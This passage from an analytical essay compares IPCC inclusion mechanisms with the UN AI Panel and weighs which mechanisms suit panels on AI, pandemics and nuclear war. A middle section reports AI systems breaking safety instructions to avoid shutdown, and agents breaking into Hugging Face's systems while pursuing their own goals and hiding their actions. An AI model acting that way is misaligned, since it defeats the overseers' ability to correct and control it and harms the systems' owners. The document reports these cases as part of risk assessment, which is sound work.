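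The limit of two members per nationality spreads seats less evenly than it seems to. The United States and China have two nationals each, but at least seven members work in the United States, and only the two Chinese members work in China. Princeton alone has as many members as China. Adding a limit by workplace would have spread the seats more widely, but it might have excluded some of the people from small countries who know most about AI.

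### Did breadth dilute the warnings?

The two 2026 reports are a rough test of the fear that a scientific report under the UN would weaken the content on risk. The executive summary of the United Nations report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It adds that there is a lack of reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Forty people from five regions agreed to publish this, although the report states that no member has to endorse every point.

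The UN AI Panel, however, gave these dangers much less space. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues devotes about seven pages each to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons, and eight to loss of control. The main text of the UN report is 39 pages long and also covers education, jobs, human rights and child safety. It has about a page on AI agents as a problem for governance and about three on security, in a section that also covers the environment. The safety report also uses scenarios and forecasts to describe what AI might be able to do by 2030. A minister could learn from either report that a catastrophe is possible, but an official deciding which safeguards to require would need the safety report.

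The UN report is much stronger on development. Three of its eight main findings are about the uneven spread of AI and what countries need to benefit from it. It describes how AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and explains that this prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. It suggests regional AI safety institutes, joint doctoral programmes and help for local developers. The safety report has no chapter on any of this. It notes that probably fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but concentrates on risks.

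The UN report also connects development to AI risk, arguing that countries in the Global South are more vulnerable to misuse of AI because they have less capacity to withstand and repair the damage. A report that treated development as a separate topic could easily omit this.

The members' nationalities don't explain all of these differences. The General Assembly told the UN AI Panel to assess opportunities as well as risks, so a panel of 40 Europeans would also have had to write about benefits. Bengio leads both projects, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN AI Panel, were senior advisers to the safety report. Both reports use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the problem that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. The warnings might have been milder under another chair. The overlap also makes the reports' agreement weaker evidence that they are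 right, because a mistake Bengio made in one would probably reappear in the other.

A brief that the UN AI Panel published on 21 September is better evidence against dilution. It covered an incident about two months earlier, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

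The press release gives poor basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but says it is more concerning that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't present the uncertainty about one as reassuring. It also discusses methods that aviation and medicine use to manage danger, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

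A geographically broad panel can evidently produce a pointed warning within weeks. The panel could build on a short investigation of the break-in that METR had published in August. The panel also issued the brief as an advance unedited version, and a single incident is easier to assess than a whole field. Still, the IPCC has no procedure for publishing anything like it so quickly.

Breadth may have weakened the UN report in another way. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the report's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio traces official definitions back to 2019 and argues that they have gradually left out the people who design and train these systems. In Salvaggio's view, an apparent attempt at neutrality has hidden who is responsible for the harm.

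This complaint is fair about the definition but less fair about the whole report. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the report names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm in one passage. In another, it says that private companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. But a definition is easier to copy into a law than a paragraph on page 38, so the consensus wording could matter more than the better passages.

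### Governments had no hand in it

The UN AI Panel differs from both the IPCC and the Carnegie plan because governments appointed its members but had no formal part in the writing. There are now two yearly reports that scientists control, instead of one slow report and one fast one. No process exists for officials and scientists to work through the findings together, which is what Pouget and colleagues wanted most from the UN.

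Some supporters of the UN AI Panel worried about its authority before it had published anything. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, described the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy as fragile. Oweke wrote that a body that loses this balance loses authority and withers.

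The reception so far gives little reason to think that regional balance alone will provide this authority. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted him praising independent science "drawn from every region". But Guterres had proposed the members, so his praise is weak evidence that anyone else trusts them. It is hard to name a government that has changed a policy because of either report.

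The most direct attack on the UN AI Panel's independence concerns money. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close links to donors who had also financed companies it was assessing. Members must declare their own interests, and some work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of this proves that a donor or employer changed a finding. But choosing members from every region doesn't answer such criticism, because a geographically balanced panel can still depend on a few rich funders.

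The UN AI Panel did not ask officials to review drafts, so it also lost what Hughes sees as a way of winning their support. Its report came out five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, which left a ministry in Burkina Faso with nobody working on AI less than a week to read the same text as everyone else. If the IPCC had produced the report, the ministry would have seen a draft months earlier and had at least eight weeks to comment.

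## Which inclusion mechanisms are worth keeping, changing or dropping?

An eight-week review would have given that ministry time to comment, but parts of the draft would have gone out of date in the meantime. The IPCC's two review rounds take at least 16 weeks. If the trend in the UN AI Panel's report continued, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 in that time, so a figure that was accurate at the start would be too low by the end. Over a single four-week round, it would grow by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2.

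Open review still lets outsiders catch mistakes and governments see the text before it is final, which are its two purposes. But it relied on the subject changing slowly, and AI changes quickly. Each of the other mechanisms also needs to be checked for whether the reason for it and the conditions it relied on still hold. The answers often differ between frontier AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

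### Review, open calls and selection criteria

A panel on nuclear war could copy the IPCC's review almost exactly, because the physics of soot won't change in eight weeks and comments on topics such as Australian wheat won't reveal how to build a bomb. A few specialists should check a draft on engineered pandemics for dangerous details before it goes public, and reviewers should have a private address for comments that are unsafe to publish. For AI, one four-week round seems about right, and the writers could add the newest figures afterwards, marked as unreviewed.

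According to Slade and colleagues, the growing number of review comments was one of the pressures on authors and staff in the sixth assessment, while the governments with the most to learn often send none. Several small governments could send one joint comment through a regional body. The IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026), a progress report on inclusion, includes a draft recommendation to hold informal sessions for practitioners, young people and others who wouldn't normally send written comments. The report's draft recommendations come from a 2025 expert meeting whose 114 participants didn't agree on everything, and they are not IPCC policy.

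Open calls take little staff time and suit all three subjects, as long as people can apply without going through an official. The IPCC has missed candidates from some countries because it relies on focal points, and those countries' focal points nominate nobody. The UN AI Panel's open call let people apply directly. At 15 minutes each, sorting its 2,600 applications would take one person 650 hours, or about four months of work.

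A call for nominations can also bring back people who did little last time. Slade and colleagues report that governments may renominate them, and that the bureau may not know how little they did. The IPCC replaces most of its support staff between cycles, so this knowledge is easily lost. A yearly assessment could keep the same staff and a simple record of who delivered their text.

The selection criteria are also worth copying, but a new panel should publish author counts by both citizenship and place of work. The IPCC credits Africa with 15.7 per cent of the seventh assessment's 664 authors, or about 104 people, but only about 70 authors work there. The IPCC probably assigned many authors to regions by citizenship, in which case about a third of its African authors work on other continents. For questions that depend on judgement, the panel should also record where people trained and with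 whom they publish.

Timing also matters. The draft recommendations would have selectors send statistics on their planned list to the Gender Action Team before any invitations go out, while they can still change the list. The IPCC's usual report to governments comes too late for changes and can only explain the selection.

### Chairs, travel and assistants

Pairing a chair from a richer country with one from a poorer country costs almost nothing and gives the chair from the poorer country a say in the outline and the choice of authors. The UN AI Panel has a similar arrangement, with one Canadian and one Filipino chair. Pairing can work for any of the three risks if both chairs have staff.

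The IPCC often failed to provide support staff for co-chairs from developing countries. Hughes writes that the staff mostly sat in the richer co-chair's institution, so that institution's scientific vision and research networks dominated the reports. In the sixth assessment, some staff worked alongside the developing-country co-chairs, and some of those countries paid for them. The IPCC offers co-chairs 50,000 francs a year, which might pay for one junior employee, while a support unit has five to ten employees. The IPCC's fundraising paper includes two savings plans. The milder one would halve this money, and the stricter one would end it. A new panel should have one support office that works for both chairs, and should pay for it from its own budget.

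Pairing a chair from the North with one from the South may also be the wrong rule. For AI, an American and a Chinese chair would satisfy it while leaving out every country without frontier models. A better rule would pair a chair from a country that builds the technology with one from a country that is only affected by it. A panel on nuclear war could similarly pair a chair from a nuclear-armed state with one from a state without nuclear weapons.

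Travel funding has several known faults. Delegates have had to leave before late-running meetings ended, which flexible tickets and spare hotel nights would prevent. If two extra nights cost 500 francs, they would add an eighth to the cost of a 4,000-franc journey and keep the rest of the money from being partly wasted. Eligibility is a harder problem. According to the IPCC's draft recommendations, many countries that receive support are now richer than several that don't, and part of the fund may help institutions in the Global North. One recommendation is for the bureau to compare eligibility by residence with eligibility by citizenship. Residence seems better if the aim is to help people whose employers can't pay.

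A fast panel will have to hold many of its meetings online, as the UN AI Panel did with its first. The IPCC's draft recommends a hybrid option for most meetings, which would help parents of young children and people who can't get visas. But going fully online would have drawbacks. The IPCC's strictest savings plan would cut planned spending in 2027 from 9.8 million francs to 3.1 million, but it would also end the translation of the seventh assessment. This would exclude readers who rely on translations, as well as people who would have travelled to meetings. People who have never met also find it harder to disagree frankly online, so an author team should meet in person at least once near the start.

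Research assistants may be the most useful of these mechanisms. Hughes reports that developing-country authors have joined and then dropped out because of the time the work took. An AI model can now compile a list of references in minutes, so assistants would do different work from the IPCC's early chapter scientists. They could check the model's summaries against the papers, run tests, and find ministry reports and hospital records that aren't online. This would help with any of the three risks and also train the assistants. The IPCC's draft calls for more chapter scientists from the Global South and a formal programme for them. The citation should also include their names.

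### Teaching chapter teams to share the floor

Authors who have been appointed and given travel funding and an assistant may still not speak in meetings. The IPCC is trying to fix this with training. In November 2025 it signed a three-year contract with the consultancy EY for sessions on gender, diversity, equity and inclusion. The first was an introduction at the joint authors' meeting in Paris that December. Coordinating lead authors of the special report on cities had a session in Oslo in January, and 46 bureau members and staff attended another in February. EY will also train trainers and draft an action plan.

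There is a reasonable case for training, since the complaints about the sixth assessment were largely about how people treated each other. But there are no results yet, and attendance figures won't show whether it works. The draft recommendations suggest monitoring speaking times and reporting them if necessary, which would be more useful than counting attendance. The IPCC could train some chapter teams earlier than others and compare how evenly their members spoke and how much of each member's text was kept.

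A fast panel may not have time for the full course. The IPCC took from January to October 2025 to choose the trainers, more than twice as long as the UN AI Panel took to produce its first report. A fast panel could still adopt some of the simpler practices in the draft, such as silent writing periods and anonymous questions. Five minutes of silent writing helps shy newcomers and keeps the group from converging too early.

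### Access to models instead of journals

Some requests from developing countries have little to do with who writes the report. In April 2026, before the UN AI Panel had published anything, *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) set out what the panel should study. The paper gives the personal views of Danish, who works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries.

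The paper has three priorities. The first is AI's effect on poorer economies, including how much value companies take from these countries' data and whether AI's gains come from replacing workers. The second is access to AI, especially to frontier models, and a fair share of the benefits. The third is the scattered set of forums for discussing AI rules, where Danish thinks developing countries' priorities often get lost. The paper cites Uruguay, which, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, also stressed equitable access and narrower digital divides.

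These questions hardly mention catastrophe, so a panel that studied only extinction could answer few of them, even with perfect regional balance. The UN AI Panel's July report partly addressed them, with three main findings on the uneven spread of AI. But Danish also wants the panel to advocate funding for developing countries to take part in AI governance. The panel's mandate doesn't let it recommend policies, so governments that want such advice will have to get it elsewhere.

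Access to frontier models is the request that would also help a panel on catastrophes. Free access to journals would still be enough for research on nuclear war, because most of the climate and crop modelling is published, and for much of the work on pandemics. It would help much less with AI, where many papers are already free but few people have access to the models, the computing power to test them or the skills to run a test.

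A panel could offer access in three steps:

- every author gets an account with the leading released models and some money to use them
- authors with a specific test in mind get computing time on models whose weights anyone can download
- a few trained members get deeper access to restricted models, under written agreements with the company and its government

The first step needs few resources and would at least stop people writing about systems they have never used. The third is the hardest to obtain, and a company could use it to favour people friendly to it, so the panel should pick the members and the questions. The panel should also let authors prompt the systems directly, because authors who have to send each prompt through an office will soon stop sending them. The IPCC's library service made a similar mistake when it made authors wait for librarians.

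The treaty organisation that monitors for nuclear tests has a comparable arrangement. It sends data from its worldwide sensor network to every member state that wants it and trains national analysts to use it, so a small country can check a claim about an explosion without owning the network. But governments built that network together, while AI companies own their models and can refuse access to them.

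### Placements with evaluators

People who are given access to AI models also have to be trained to test them, because a bad test is worse than none. The IPCC's scholarships support two years of study, which suits climate science and would suit research on crops after a nuclear war. In AI, the models a student started with would be obsolete by the end of the two years. A placement of three to six months with an evaluator such as METR or Britain's AI Security Institute would teach more of the skills an assessment needs.

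One precedent is a programme that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has run since 2000 for chemists and engineers, mostly from developing countries. It combines lectures with a few weeks at a working chemical plant. In biosecurity, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore has run a fellowship for early-career specialists since 2012, and it is part-time so that fellows can keep their jobs at home. In AI safety, MATS pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, mainly in Berkeley and London, while the ILINA Program trains Africans closer to home.

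Organisers usually judge such programmes by how many alumni work in the field. That number is weak evidence that a programme works, because applicants are already keen and selectors pick the best of them. Comparing alumni with strong applicants who just missed a place would be more informative, as it would for the IPCC's scholarships.

Unlike journal access, placements can also draw talented people away from their home countries. A Ghanaian who spends six months with an evaluator in London may get a job there, which is good for AI safety and for the Ghanaian but doesn't build capacity in Ghana. A panel that wants to build that capacity should pay for a year's work at a Ghanaian university or regulator after the placement. The extra year is unnecessary if the panel only wants good evaluators from varied backgrounds, because it then doesn't matter where they live.

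Security is the other obstacle. An evaluator that has promised to protect a company's secrets may be unable to admit a visitor, and some governments would refuse a visa or a clearance. Visitors could still work on released models and on old tests whose results are public. For engineered pandemics, trainees could be placed in outbreak detection or laboratory safety, where they can do useful work without seeing anything that would help an attacker.

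### Regional studies of vulnerability

Regional knowledge is useful for any catastrophe that leaves survivors, but continents are rarely the best way to divide the work. A report on nuclear winter could group countries by their food and fuel imports, and one on pandemics could separate islands that can close their borders from countries that can't. One on AI could look at countries that depend on a single payment network or a foreign cloud company. Danish similarly argues that, in economics, global averages hide most of what a government needs to know for its own plans.

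Short national studies would therefore be more useful than long chapters on Africa or Asia. The Argentine study of food without sunlight relied on 11 interviews, so a first version need not cost much. The panel could publish a common list of questions for national teams to answer, then compare the results. The list could ask how long the country could feed itself without imports, who would take charge if ministers fell ill, and which essential services would stop if one large data centre failed. Some answers would reveal weak points that attackers could target, so governments should be able to leave out precise locations.

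For the rare scenario that nobody could survive anywhere, the panel can skip this work and spend the money on prevention.

### Evidence that nobody has published

The IPCC's rule that reviewers may ask for a copy of any document excludes an AI company's internal test results. It also excludes knowledge that an Indigenous community will share only on certain conditions. In both cases, somebody outside the assessment controls the evidence.

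The UN's biodiversity platform has more experience than the IPCC in working with Indigenous knowledge. IIED's *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments* draws on interviews with nine authors who have worked with such knowledge in the two bodies. The biodiversity platform holds regional dialogues with Indigenous participants, who check the written record before it is published for chapter authors to cite. The platform also accepts posters and audio recordings. During the IPCC's sixth assessment, some lead authors worked around the rules by helping to publish a compendium of Indigenous and local knowledge, with the holders' consent, and then citing it.

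The IPCC's seventh assessment is the first with Indigenous people among its coordinating lead authors. IIED's *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report*, a project that runs until March 2028, aims to support a more diverse group of authors and reviewers. The briefing's nine interviewees had all chosen to work with Indigenous knowledge, so their accounts are a better guide to what can be done than to what sceptical colleagues think of such work.

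Some local knowledge is relevant to catastrophes. Communities near old nuclear test sites know what happened to their people and land, and families who have lived through famine know which wild plants kept them alive. Oral accounts of past epidemics may record how villages isolated themselves. Such knowledge doesn't help determine whether a frontier model is deceiving its testers, and seeking it for that purpose would be tokenism.

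Several interviewees want Indigenous contributors to have complete control over their own text, including the replies to reviewers, on the grounds that outside experts have often taken Indigenous knowledge out of context and used it without permission. But a panel should not let an AI company control a passage about its own model, and an assessment has to weigh all its evidence. A fair division would let Indigenous contributors decide whether to share their knowledge and how their words appear, while the chapter's authors decide how much a conclusion depends on that knowledge.

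For any unpublished evidence, a report could state who directly observed what it describes, whether anyone independent has checked it, and whether the holder withheld any of it. An elder's account of edible plants might rate well on direct observation, and a botanist could help with the independent check. METR's account of the evidence that Anthropic redacted would rate fairly well on the first and third criteria but badly on independent checking. Readers could then see why the report's authors trusted one claim more than another, even without seeing the evidence.

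### Should governments approve every line?

Line-by-line approval is easier to defend than its critics often admit. It makes officials read the science and produces a text that governments find hard to disown, while the UN AI Panel's faster method does neither.

The procedure works only if the text can wait, every delegate may see it and most governments want to finish it. A summary on AI could not wait, and not every delegate could see one based on restricted biology or cryptography. A summary on nuclear war could meet both of those conditions and still fail the third, because Britain, France and Russia voted against having a panel at all. Approval by consensus would give each of them a say over every sentence about the effects of its own weapons. Hughes notes that the IPCC's need for consensus requires authors and delegates to accommodate every strongly held objection that someone voices.

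AI companies would also want to take part when governments approve a text. In the IPCC's first two cycles, environmental and industry groups could speak at that stage. That changed after a 1995 session at which people saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, dealing with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to slow the proceedings. AI companies know their subject even more directly and have even more to lose from the wording, so they should comment in writing and in public, like any other reviewer.

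Approval is expensive as well, since delegates from all over the world have to travel to it.

Governments could get much of the benefit of approving a report by approving its questions instead of its findings. Agreeing on the outline every two or three years would let the countries that Danish writes about put access and jobs on the agenda. Governments would then comment on drafts, receive written replies and publish a dissent if they still disagreed, as Ireland's adviser did in 2024. After publication, officials and authors could spend two days going through the findings together, which would recover some of the learning that Hughes values without giving anyone a veto. Full approval might still suit a slow report on a settled matter, such as how to feed people after a loss of sunlight.

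### Quotas on small technical teams

A quota forces people to search for candidates, as the IPCC's minimum for each chapter may have done. The draft recommendations now raise the idea of minimum numbers for neglected subregions. Such minimums are easy to meet on a panel of 40 or among 664 authors, and they leave plenty of room for choice.

Regional quotas work badly on a team of six that has to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. With one seat for each of the UN's five regional groups, the organiser could choose only one member freely. Suppose 50 people in the world were qualified and two worked in Africa. If the panel needed five such teams a year, those two would have to fill five seats between them, or the organiser would have to appoint someone who couldn't do the job. IIED found a similar strain among the few active Indigenous climate scholars. A weak appointment would also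 make it easier to dismiss the next African expert, even an excellent one.

A better rule would require the organiser of such a team to advertise the places, choose people by a blind test on public evidence, and publish how many from each region applied and how they did. If nobody from Africa reached the standard, the panel would know where to offer placements. The full panel, which does have regional balance, could then question the team's conclusions.

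Regional seats make sense for two kinds of small team. One reads secret evidence on behalf of the other members and so needs their trust. The other studies a regional subject, such as the aftermath of a war between India and Pakistan.

### The mechanisms side by side

The verdicts assume a panel that publishes every year or two on AI and less often on nuclear war and pandemics.

| Mechanism | Main reason | What it needs | Where that holds | Cost | Verdict |
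|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open review | Knowledge, legitimacy | A safe text that stays current | Nuclear war; pandemics after screening; AI for a few weeks | Staff time | Keep, with one short round for AI |
| Open calls | Knowledge | A way to apply without an official | All three | Low | Keep, with self-nomination |
| Selection criteria | Knowledge, legitimacy | Qualified people in most regions | All three, for a whole panel | Low | Keep, but count workplace and training too |
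| Paired chairs | Legitimacy | Equal staff | All three | Low | Keep, with one shared office |
| Travel money | Legitimacy, knowledge | Visas and steady funding | All three, if donors pay early | Medium | Keep, based on residence |
| Research assistants | Knowledge, capacity | Work that a junior can do | All three | High | Keep and expand |
| Inclusion training | Knowledge | Teams that meet often | Slow reports | Low to medium | Test it; adopt the simple meeting rules now |
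| Journal access | Knowledge | Evidence in journals | Nuclear war; much of pandemics; little of AI | Low to medium | Add models, computing and test training |
| Scholarships | Capacity | Skills that last and jobs at home | Nuclear war and pandemics; AI only if short | High per person | Change to placements, with a paid return |
| Regional chapters | Knowledge | Effects that differ by place | All three, unless nobody survives | Low to medium | Change to national studies of vulnerability |
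| Unpublished and Indigenous knowledge | Knowledge, legitimacy | Consent and some way to check | Effects and responses, more than probabilities | Medium | Change the standard of evidence |
| Line-by-line approval | Legitimacy | A text that can wait and that all may see | Some slow reports | High | Drop for fast or restricted findings |
| National quotas on small teams | Legitimacy | Many specialists in every region | Regional effects; rarely AI testing | Low in money, high in lost choice | Drop, with two exceptions |

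### What the support would cost

A hypothetical one-year assessment has 60 authors, 25 of whom need support. It holds four in-person meetings, and each of the 25 has a research assistant. The IPCC's standard cost of 4,000 francs a journey is for sessions of governments, so applying it to authors' meetings is an assumption. The salary of 20,000 francs for each assistant is also an assumption, and would be generous for a graduate in some countries and too low in others.

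Travel: 25 × 4 × 4,000 = 400,000 francs

Assistants: 25 × 20,000 = 500,000 francs

The total is 900,000 francs, or 13 per cent of the 6.9 million the IPCC Trust Fund spent in 2025. If assistants cost twice as much, it rises to 1.4 million, or 20 per cent. Giving each of the 60 authors 2,000 francs (also an assumed figure) for models and computing would add 120,000 to the original total. A year of travel support for the authors would cost less than the 480,000 francs the IPCC spends on bringing developing-country delegates to one session.

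The comparison leaves out many costs on both sides. Governments pay for the IPCC's support units separately, and employers pay most authors' salaries. The imaginary assessment would also need an office, translators and editors. Authors without an employer willing to cover their time might need to be paid for it, and 10,000 francs for each of the 25 would add 250,000.

Even so, the amount is small enough that receiving it reliably matters more than its size. The IPCC estimated in its fundraising paper that it needs at least 5.8 million francs a year, 52 per cent more than it received in 2025, to finish the seventh assessment as planned and keep a reserve for closing down. At the 2026 climate meetings in Bonn, its deputy secretary, Ermira Fida, said that only 19 per cent of the year's approved budget had arrived, according to the Pacific news service PINA. In November, *Global Science Panel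 Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that scientists working on the new reports had warned of a funding crunch in an open letter. Governments agreed the 2027 budget only on 4 December, less than a month before what Carbon Brief called a "looming cliff-edge" at the end of the year.

When money runs short, supported authors drop out first, because the others can pay their own way. A new panel should therefore already have three years' funding, 2.7 million francs in this example, before it appoints anyone. If donors offered only half of that, the organisers could keep all 25 authors by holding two of the four meetings online and hiring the assistants half-time, which would bring the yearly cost down to 450,000 francs.
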